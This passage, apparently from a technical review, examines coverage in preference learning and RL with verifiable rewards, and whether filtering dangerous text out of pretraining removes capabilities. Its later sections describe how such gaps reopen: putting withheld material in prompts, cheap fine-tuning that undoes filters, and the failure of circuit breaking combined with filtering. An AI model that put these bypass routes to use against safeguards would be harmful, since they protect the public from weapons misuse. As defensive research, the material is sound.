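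They prove that DPO has a guarantee only under global coverage, which means that for some number C,

q(y | x) / p(y | x) ≤ C for every prompt, every answer and every policy q.

This is all-policy coverage again, with C as the concentrability coefficient. The analysis assumes that the starting model wrote the compared answers, so p is also the logging policy. DPO's shortfall is then at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implied rewards on the starting model's answers.

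Real language models give every answer some probability, so C is technically finite. But if each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.1, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and C is at least 10¹⁰⁰, which is so large that a guarantee containing it is useless.

RLHF needs only partial coverage, meaning that the same kind of limit has to hold only for policies whose KL divergence from the starting model is at most 2R/β, where R is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. RLHF stays in that region because its penalty applies to the answers the model writes, so a drift towards the third answer would raise the penalty immediately. DPO compares the model with the starting model only on the answers in the log.

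Partial coverage can still be poor. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, the permitted divergence is 20, so the model's typical answer can become about 485 million times as likely as before. Jiang and Xie's criticism of penalties based on logarithms applies here too. Although the model generates new answers during RLHF, its reward model is trained on the old comparisons. Sampling keeps the model near its starting point but doesn't supply new evidence about answers that nobody judged.

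### When moving outside the data helps

Raising the probability of an unjudged answer is sometimes correct. Song and colleagues simulated 100 possible answers whose rewards depended on 16 shared features. The comparisons covered 50 of the answers, but not the best one. Both DPO and an online method raised the best answer's probability, even as the preferred answers in the log became less likely on average. The shared features let the methods extrapolate, much as the assumption about severity did for drug A.

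In another simulation, 500 answers shared no features, so judging one gave no information about the others. The comparisons covered half of the answers. DPO still raised the average probability of the other half, although the log contained no evidence about their rewards.

Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid method, HyPO, on real language models. HyPO keeps the DPO loss and adds the KL penalty, which it calculates on answers the model writes during training and nobody has to judge. On a summarization task with GPT-4 as judge, HyPO raised the win rate of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 42.2% to 46.4%, and of one twice the size from 44.4% to 50.5%. It also cut the KL divergence by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. The smaller model's gain in win rate is uncertain because results varied by about 2.5 points across three runs.

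On one chat benchmark, DPO lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. These results support the theory's account of drift. But HyPO did worse on summaries than full RLHF, so drift doesn't explain the whole difference. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better to new answers.

### Collecting comparisons during training

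Developers can also collect new judgements as the model changes. In on-policy DPO, the current model writes pairs of answers, a judge compares them, DPO updates the model, and the cycle repeats. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* why this can work much better than training on a fixed log. A large enough first batch moves the model closer to the best policy. The model's next answers are then more like that policy's, so the next batch has better coverage and reduces the error further.

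A method confined to the starting model's answers needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε² to get within ε of the best policy. C now measures how well policies in the starting region cover the best one. On-policy DPO needs about R²/ε² or C × ln(R/ε) comparisons, whichever is larger, where R is the size of the starting region. If C is 1,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.01, on-policy DPO needs 250,000 comparisons and the confined method needs 10 million. These figures leave out constants, some logarithms and the number of features.

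Both methods still need roughly C comparisons before they can make reliable progress. If the starting model almost never gives a good answer, sampling from it won't help much at first. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of the answers from a separate distribution designed in advance to cover all the features. This removes the dependence on C. Their proofs assume simple models and judges who follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If the judges are biased, the method learns their biased preferences.

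In their summarization experiment, on-policy DPO improved substantially over five rounds. Ordinary DPO, trained five times on the first round's comparisons, stopped improving early and then got somewhat worse. The on-policy model also received more comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether it did better because its data was better placed or because it had more. On a chat benchmark, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised a model's win rate from 32.0% to 45.4%, while ordinary DPO raised it to 41.3%.

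### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such a check instead of a reward model. The language model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

This removes the fixed log of answers, but the attempts still come from what the model learned in pretraining. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem with no correct attempt gives training nothing to reinforce. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 tries and makes eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 0.8%. Over 100 such rounds, it rises to 55%. This is a near-gap like the one in the hospital's log, except that the model can produce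 the missing examples itself, while the hospital has to wait for patients.

Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable. They often measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability s on each attempt, the expected value is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

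Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1%. After training, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. Its average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The starting models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

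Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues chose 25 problems that the starting model rarely got right, from an easier benchmark, and read its solutions. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution contained a valid chain of reasoning. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve, because those solutions filled part of the gap in its own data.

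Later studies reached different conclusions partly because they counted different things as new.

| Study | Task | What counted as new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mathematics, programming, visual reasoning | Problems the starting model missed in up to 1,024 attempts | 0% to 1% of problems on two mathematics tests |
| Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys* | Physics and mathematics | Problems the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts | A net gain of at most 2.1 points |
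| Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | Chess puzzles | Correct moves with a starting probability below 5% | More common on harder puzzles |
| *AuXSpec* (2026) | Formal descriptions of what programs should do | Problems the starting model missed in 256 attempts | 33 of 300 problems |

Yang examined 20 released models and found that most of their gains came from finishing within the length limit or using known methods more reliably. The trained model alone had appeared to solve 144 physics problems, but just 3.5% of these cases held up after further attempts or a close reading.

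Yang notes that Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's 20 models include ProRL v2, which came from that line of work. At the response length used in its training, its entire gain on physics came from finishing within the limit. However, this result depends on which problems count as unsolved. If they include problems that the starting model never answered correctly but sometimes ran out of space on, ProRL v2's net gain in new problems is 6.7 points. Across the 20 models, longer training had little correlation with solving new problems reliably.

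Shen and colleagues could examine this more closely in chess because they controlled the pretraining data and could check every move. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning brought some neglected correct moves into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. A move could count as neglected even if the starting model gave it a probability of 4%. The starting model would produce such a move at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time, so the move was already within its range.

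*AuXSpec* gives the strongest evidence of the four that training can widen the range of problems a model solves. The starting model solved only one problem that the trained model didn't. With eight attempts, the trained model solved 88.2% of the problems, while the starting model solved 85.7% with 256. However, the starting model had already been fine-tuned, which may have narrowed what it could do. The test also can't show whether the starting model would have caught up after thousands of attempts.

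### Proofs that no corpus contained

In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No training corpus contained such a proof. A month earlier, an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Anthropic published the refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

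These results show that a language model can produce solutions its corpus didn't cover. They don't contradict the measurements by Yue and colleagues, who tested much smaller models on separate attempts at benchmark problems. A search can find a proof that a model would almost never produce in a single attempt. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. A single attempt at the whole proof succeeds with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a checker can confirm each step before the model continues, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 1,000 in all.

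Real proofs are harder than that, because Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it is useful. It is also unclear from the Riemann proof how much came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or the search itself. Claude didn't work alone either. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

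A gap therefore limits a system confined to its log more than one that can generate attempts and check them. DPO on a fixed log does neither. RLHF generates attempts but scores them with a reward model that has its own gaps. A proof checker works equally well on arguments that nobody has written before, which is why search can go so far in mathematics. Checked attempts might also help a model fill gaps that its developers made on purpose. Medicine has no equivalent of a proof checker. A language model could easily propose drug A for severe patients, but finding out whether they recover would still require giving it to some of them.

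## Does removing text from pretraining remove a capability?

Developers who filter data for safety deliberately create a structural gap by removing dangerous material from a corpus before training. A model that never learned something dangerous can't reveal it, however someone words the request. Filtering is especially useful for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and easily undo safeguards added after pretraining.

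Deleting records doesn't always remove the information they contain, because it can sometimes be inferred from the records that remain. Suppose a hospital has a complete log in which 70% of mild patients recover on drug A, 80% of mild patients recover on drug B, and 50% of severe patients recover on A. The hospital then deletes the records of every severe patient who got B. A simple regression would still estimate a 60% recovery rate for the missing group, which is correct if severity lowers the recovery rate by the same amount on both drugs. A text corpus contains far more overlapping information than this log, so the only way to find out whether removing text removes a capability is to train a model without that text and test it.

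### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific papers and question-and-answer examples.

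Their full filter has two stages:

1. A list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the target topics. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them.
2. A classifier, a smaller model that reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to remove.

The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes everything the word list flags, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the later mixture. The weak version filters the web documents the same way but uses the classifier on the later mixture, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Running both stages on the whole corpus would have added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

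| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, fill-in | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on each of the first three tests. In the fill-in test, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of four possible answers and count the most probable as its choice. They never show the model the four answers together. On this test, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing, though its general abilities were nearly intact. The weakly filtered model's higher general average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model.

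The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been withheld, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

Filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Filtering had removed stored facts but not the ability to read and apply new ones, so a filtered model with a search tool might be able to look up what it was missing. The researchers point out that a person could also use the search tool directly, so the model may add little.

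### How 2.9 points became 33%

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report a 33% reduction in performance on a test of harmful knowledge, although accuracy fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%. The larger figure comes from measuring accuracy above the 25% that guessing would score:

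share of performance remaining = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8/8.7 = 0.67.

It is reasonable to correct for lucky guesses when measuring the change. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is k + 0.25 × (1 − k). By this formula, the unfiltered model knew 11.6% of the answers and the filtered model knew 7.7%. Filtering therefore removed about a third of the model's knowledge, though the unfiltered model knew few of the answers to begin with.

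The small starting amount also makes the percentage less certain. Both accuracies have a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are independent standard errors, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 22% to 44%. The figure also depends on how strict the filter is. Chen and colleagues tried several cutoffs and chose one that caused no significant drop on their harmless tests.

The same formula applies to the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The strong filter removed 42% of the above-chance performance on the multiple-choice test and all of it on the fill-in test. The filter and models are the same in both cases, so the apparent size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

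### Tests that misreport the gap

Both teams used questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. By the formula above, a model that used this trick would appear to know 28% of the answers without knowing any biology.

They then gave three other language models the possible answers without the questions, and the models scored 50% to 55%. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right, so the researchers removed these from their multiple-choice test. This is why the scores in the table are lower than on the full benchmark. The strongly filtered model still got 49% of the removed questions right. Hints probably remain in the other questions, which might explain why filtering looks less effective on the multiple-choice test than on the fill-in test.

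A test can also make the effect of filtering look too large. If the filter also removed many exam questions, the filtered model might do badly because the format was unfamiliar. To check this, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any with flagged biology. Both models improved by about 2 points, so the difference between them hardly changed.

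In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by adding false documents about dangerous biology to the training data. This raised the filtered model's scores on several tests. They suspect the false documents made the model familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better. If so, a higher score doesn't always mean that a model has learned more facts.

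An average score can hide differences between topics. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They scored each model by the correlation between its predicted ranking of mutation effects and the measured ranking. In their largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124, but the drop was 0.342 for retroviruses and only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the filter had worked on viruses in general.

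### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. A document filter has trouble with short passages in otherwise harmless text. For example, GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in the English web pages used to train it. Removing every document with such a phrase would also discard a lot of English text.

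The experiments tested two kinds of token filtering. Loss masking lets the model read a medical word as context but doesn't train it to predict that word. Removal also replaces the word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

To find the medical tokens, the researchers labelled a sample of text with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They then trained a classifier that needs much less compute to imitate those labels on the full corpus. For one model size, they varied the strictness of both the token filter and the document filter. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did.

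Rathi and Radford report that, in their largest models, removing tokens caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, while removing documents caused one of about 30-fold. They calculated these figures as follows:

1. They measured how well the filtered model predicts the text of medical articles.
2. They worked out how much computing an unfiltered model needs to predict the articles equally well.
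3. They divided the computing used to train the filtered model by that amount.

The token-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, a 7,000-fold slowdown. Prediction improves slowly as computing grows, so the filtered model's error is far less than 7,000 times higher. If ten times as much computing reduces prediction error by 11%, a 7,000-fold slowdown means about 57% more error, and a 30-fold slowdown about 19% more. The slowdown doesn't measure how hard it would be to teach the filtered model medicine later.

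The 7,000-fold figure may also depend on extrapolation. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and in this kind of experiment compute grows roughly with the square of model size. The smallest model would therefore have used about 1/870 as much compute as the largest. To get 1/7,000, the researchers would have had to extend their curve well below the smallest model.

Other tests also showed a large loss of medical knowledge. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine, though token filtering slightly reduced their biology scores. Another language model graded written answers to health questions and rated the token-filtered models' answers about 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". As with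 rare facts such as birthdays, a model may produce a plausible falsehood about a missing topic unless its developers teach it to decline.

### Refusing questions about a missing topic

A model might need to know about a dangerous topic to recognize and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones, then asking them new questions of both kinds.

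The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The document-filtered model did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The researchers suggest that refusal is easy to learn after token removal because the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't.

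The filtered models had trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease, because both were missing from their training data. A developer would therefore find it hard to make such a model answer questions about one missing topic and refuse questions about another.

The result concerns missing knowledge, so it may not apply to efforts to change how a model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

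### Larger models

Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) found the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues found it in protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In all three studies, the models kept most of their other abilities.

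Filtered models can improve on the missing topic as they get larger, even while they fall further behind unfiltered models. In the protein study, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models and by 0.071 between the smallest and largest filtered models, none of which had trained on viral proteins. The larger filtered models were better at predicting viral mutations from what they had learned about other proteins.

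As models get larger, filtering becomes more effective relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, but the filtered model's ability to do dangerous things still grows. If that growth continues, a large filtered model could eventually overtake a small unfiltered one.

A model can learn more about a topic missing from its training data when that topic closely resembles the rest of the corpus. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and left out certain themes. One model that never saw stories about deadlines could predict them about as well as an unfiltered model that was 65% of the way through training, because these stories share most of their words and plots with other stories. Medicine has a more distinctive vocabulary, so removing medical text weakens a model more on that topic.

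### Classifier errors

A filter can miss target documents or flag harmless ones. Recall is the share of target documents that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are targets. In one test, the word list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, so it caught nearly all the dangerous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

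The filter's precision on the web was probably much lower, because more than a third of the documents in that test were about the target topics, while relatively few web documents are. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version that removed a flagged document only if the classifier gave it a score of at least 0.5. It removed 0.94% of the web documents, while the strong filter removed 8.42%. This suggests that only about one in nine of the documents the strong filter removed was about dangerous biology.

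Even 98% recall can leave a lot of dangerous text in the corpus. The web portion contained about 410 million documents. If the word list correctly flagged close to 0.94% of them, the 2% of dangerous documents it missed would number nearly 80,000.

Missed documents can make filtering much less effective. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. Filtering worked much less well when even a small share of the Spanish stories got through. Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern when they deliberately added errors to their medical labels, with the first few errors doing the most damage.

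A developer can make up for a poor classifier by using a stricter cutoff, which catches more of the target text but removes more useful text. Rathi and Radford found that this can work well for large models, because they can learn ordinary subjects from the text that remains. But stricter filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything.

A classifier that does well in testing may also fail in use. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers by their F1 score,

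F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best classifier scored 0.96, but running it on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute. The researchers instead used a smaller classifier, which scored 0.94, and tried using the best one to recheck the documents the smaller one flagged. Models trained with this two-step filter scored slightly higher on the harmful-knowledge test than models trained without any filter. The researchers suspect that the documents they used to test the classifiers, which a language model had written, were too different from real web pages.

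A more basic problem is that a classifier detects text about a topic, and some of the text that teaches a dangerous ability may not mention that topic. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. The protein models suggest that this is possible in principle, since they improved at predicting viral mutations without any viral proteins in their training data.

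### Useful knowledge that goes with it

Removing a subject more thoroughly usually means removing more material on related subjects. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Their weak filter removed only the biology articles, while their strict filter also removed articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, which contain some biology but are useful in their own right.

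The word list in *Deep Ignorance* has the same problem. It includes "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", so a page about how vaccines work could easily contain two flagged terms. The general tests might not detect this loss, because few of their questions cover these topics. The problem is worse in computer security, where defenders need to understand the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

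One response is to keep the dangerous material but confine what the model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues let articles labelled as biology change only a reserved part of the network, which they switched off after training. If a biology article isn't labelled, much of what the model learns from it still tends to end up in the reserved part. The method gave a better tradeoff between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than either filter did, but the model learned general knowledge 6% more slowly.

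Developers could also give a filtered model to the public and a full one to researchers who need it. Data filtering requires a separate training run for each combination of allowed subjects. Roland and colleagues instead trained one model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. This model closely matched five separately filtered models while using a fifth of the training compute.

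Filtering may also hurt performance more as models grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters that remove low-quality text, such as repetitive web pages. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The strictest version kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough.

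Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words had been shuffled. In a shuffled sentence about the capital of France, "France" and "Paris" still appear together, so a model can learn that they are connected. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would become better than training on one widely used filtered version at about 10³⁰ calculations, about 2,000 times what they estimate for today's largest pretraining runs.

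These results suggest that harmless documents removed by mistake would help a large model more than their apparent quality implies. A model that can learn from shuffled words might also learn something dangerous from the fragments that a filter misses, which could make filtering less effective. The results don't show that safety filters make large models worse, because the quality filters removed far more text (about half to 98%) than the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* (about 8%).

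### Medicine as a stand-in

Most of this evidence comes from substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. In November 2026, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) still used medicine to test whether training a model against medical text could improve on filtering alone. Even the biology questions in WMDP only measure knowledge of related facts, not whether a model can plan an experiment, interpret an image or help someone whose laboratory work has gone wrong.

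Medical knowledge could be easier or harder to remove than the dangerous knowledge that developers worry about. Medicine is a broad subject with its own vocabulary, which makes it easy to find. Dangerous biology is a small part of ordinary biology, so a model has more related material to help it work out what is missing. But some dangerous details may be as arbitrary as a birthday, and a model couldn't work those out if a filter had removed every document containing them.

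This suggests that filtering should work better against isolated facts than against skills that a model can build from general knowledge. Most tests of filtering measure knowledge of facts, so they may overstate how well it works against skills. The tested models were also small and mostly answered directly instead of reasoning at length. A model that can find new mathematical proofs may be able to work out more of what its developers removed than these models could.

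## How can a deliberate gap close again?

A gap that developers make in a training corpus may not last. The model might infer the missing information from the text that remains. A user might put the information in a prompt, or someone with a copy of the model might train it on the withheld material.

### Naming a city from distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can learn a fact that no training example states. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos each a meaningless label such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short questions and answers about the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and a known one. One example gives the distance between Santiago and City 50337 as 11,800 kilometres. No example gave a labelled city's real name, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres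 from the labelled one, so the model couldn't guess the city from its neighbours.

Together, the distances identify the city in the statistical sense, even though its name never appears in the data. One distance places the city on a circle around Santiago. A second distance, from another city, narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third normally shows which point is right. The researchers shifted each distance by up to 200 kilometres at random and then rounded it, but each label came with distances to 500 known cities, so these errors largely cancel out.

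The researchers then asked which city each label stood for, without repeating any of the distances or letting the model reason step by step. Across ten fine-tuned copies, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time, compared with 20% for picking one of the five at random. The copies also chose a typical local food from five options 57% of the time, even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5. Most of the learning probably happened during fine-tuning, because GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead.

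A single example can carry almost no information by itself. In another test, each example recorded one toss of a biased coin that landed on its favoured side either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. When asked about the bias, every model leaned towards 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin leaned further. The difference was enough to identify which coin a model had been trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

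The method also failed in some cases. GPT-3.5 could write out most of the simple arithmetic rules behind a set of inputs and outputs, including x + 883, but it struggled with more complicated rules and did badly when the examples mixed two rules. When the hidden city was Ankara, it answered Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It apparently favoured the more famous city rather than lacking the precision to separate the two, because it could tell London from Paris, which are about as far apart. The researchers therefore used only famous cities in the main test.

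Treutlein and colleagues doubted that the models of 2024 could piece together dangerous knowledge, which would require much more complex inference. Their test was also easier than recovering filtered text in one important way, because GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris in pretraining and only had to connect it to a label, whereas a filter is meant to remove the subject itself. But current models are far more capable and can reason at length before answering.

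Even so, a model can't recover a removed detail by reasoning if the remaining text doesn't determine it, just as the hospital can't learn from its log how severe patients would do on drug A.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes related experiments in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options then described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that learned 19th-century names for birds and began to respond as if it were in the 19th century. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models also absorb more from a source whose claims fit the rest of their training data.

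In these experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on data they had built around a particular pattern. In pretraining data, clues to a filtered fact would be scattered among millions of unrelated documents, which could make them harder to combine. But Treutlein and colleagues point out that the variety of pretraining data might help models combine them.

### French that the filter missed

GPT-2 learned its French from text that a filter had failed to remove. Radford and colleagues had deliberately removed web pages that weren't in English, so they were surprised that the model could translate French at all (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the roughly 40-gigabyte corpus, or one part in 4,000. Earlier work on learning to translate without paired examples had typically used about 500 times as much French.

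The researchers scored the translations using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. Its strong command of English helped it score 11.5 when translating into English, but the best comparable system scored 33.5. The small leak was enough for GPT-2 to learn to translate, though poorly, and knowledge of a related task made the leak more useful.

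*Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) found such leaks of foreign-language text in commonly used English corpora. The percentages were very small but still amounted to a lot of text. Across fifty languages, models did better on a language when more of it had leaked into their training data. This suggests that much of their ability in other languages came from the leaked text rather than from inference from English alone. The paper casts doubt on whether anyone can train a single-language model at scale, given the effort needed to remove all other languages. Most foreign-language text is also easier to recognize than a dangerous idea in ordinary scientific prose.

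### Supplying the information in a prompt

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data could still use information it had never learned when they put the relevant abstracts in its prompts. They prevented this with circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text. But every combination of safeguards they tested failed when they both fine-tuned the model on withheld material and supplied the abstract.

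Maiwald and colleagues suspect that filtering would also be less effective for protein models that look up related sequences while they run. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least monitor prompts and restrict search tools. It could also give trusted users access to a database of the missing material. It loses this control once it releases the model for anyone to download.

### Retraining a model on viral proteins

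In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere published a protein study that measured how much retraining it takes to undo the effects of a data filter. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on a corpus of about 50 million protein sequences. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.11% of the corpus). A wider filter removed all viral proteins (0.88%), and the widest also removed other proteins that closely resemble viral ones (4.8% in total).

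The models learn by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The researchers measured the models' errors with a loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right amino acid. For the smallest model, removing all viruses raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.006. For the largest, it raised the loss by 0.173, so the probability given to the right amino acid was typically about 16% lower (e^(−0.173) ≈ 0.84). The loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008 at any model size.

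Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld. They counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the computing needed to recover from the widest filter on the group of viral proteins that took longest, measured in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ calculations). The costs assume the study's price of $4 an hour for a widely used AI chip.

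| Model size | Computing, in exaFLOPs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million parameters | under 0.04 | under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

By the same method of counting, pretraining the largest model took about 6,000 exaFLOPs, or $20,000, so undoing the filter cost at most about 0.4% as much. Undoing it also made the models slightly worse at predicting other proteins, but they lost far less ability than they regained.

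Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising compute requirement might eventually protect much larger models. But the increase between the two largest sizes may come entirely from the larger model needing more compute per token. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much per token as the 650-million-parameter one. Dividing the larger model's range by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, which includes the smaller model's whole range, so both models may need the same number of tokens, about a billion.

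### Why some viruses were affected more than others

Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the increase in the largest model's loss after the researchers removed all viruses from the training data. The next family accounted for less than 7%. The unfiltered models had predicted retroviruses much better than any other viral family, so those predictions had more room to worsen. Loss also tended to increase more for other families that the unfiltered model predicted better.

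The small drop for influenza, which also appeared in the mutation tests, therefore does not by itself show that the filtered model worked out the missing proteins from similar ones. The unfiltered model may have learned little about them in the first place, in which case there was little ability to remove or recover.

Comparing the filters gives better evidence about extrapolation. In models with 650 million parameters, filtering hurt performance mostly on the viral families it removed. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but the added loss on viral proteins rose only from 0.102 to 0.161. For most families, the models seem to have needed examples from the family itself.

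Nonviral proteins that resembled the missing viral ones still helped, particularly in the largest model. When the researchers removed these proteins as well as the viral ones, the largest model's added loss rose from 0.173 to about 0.26, while the smallest model's barely changed. This roughly fits the earlier smoothness assumptions, under which records just outside a gap are informative and distant ones are not. It also suggests that larger models make better use of nearby records, although the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

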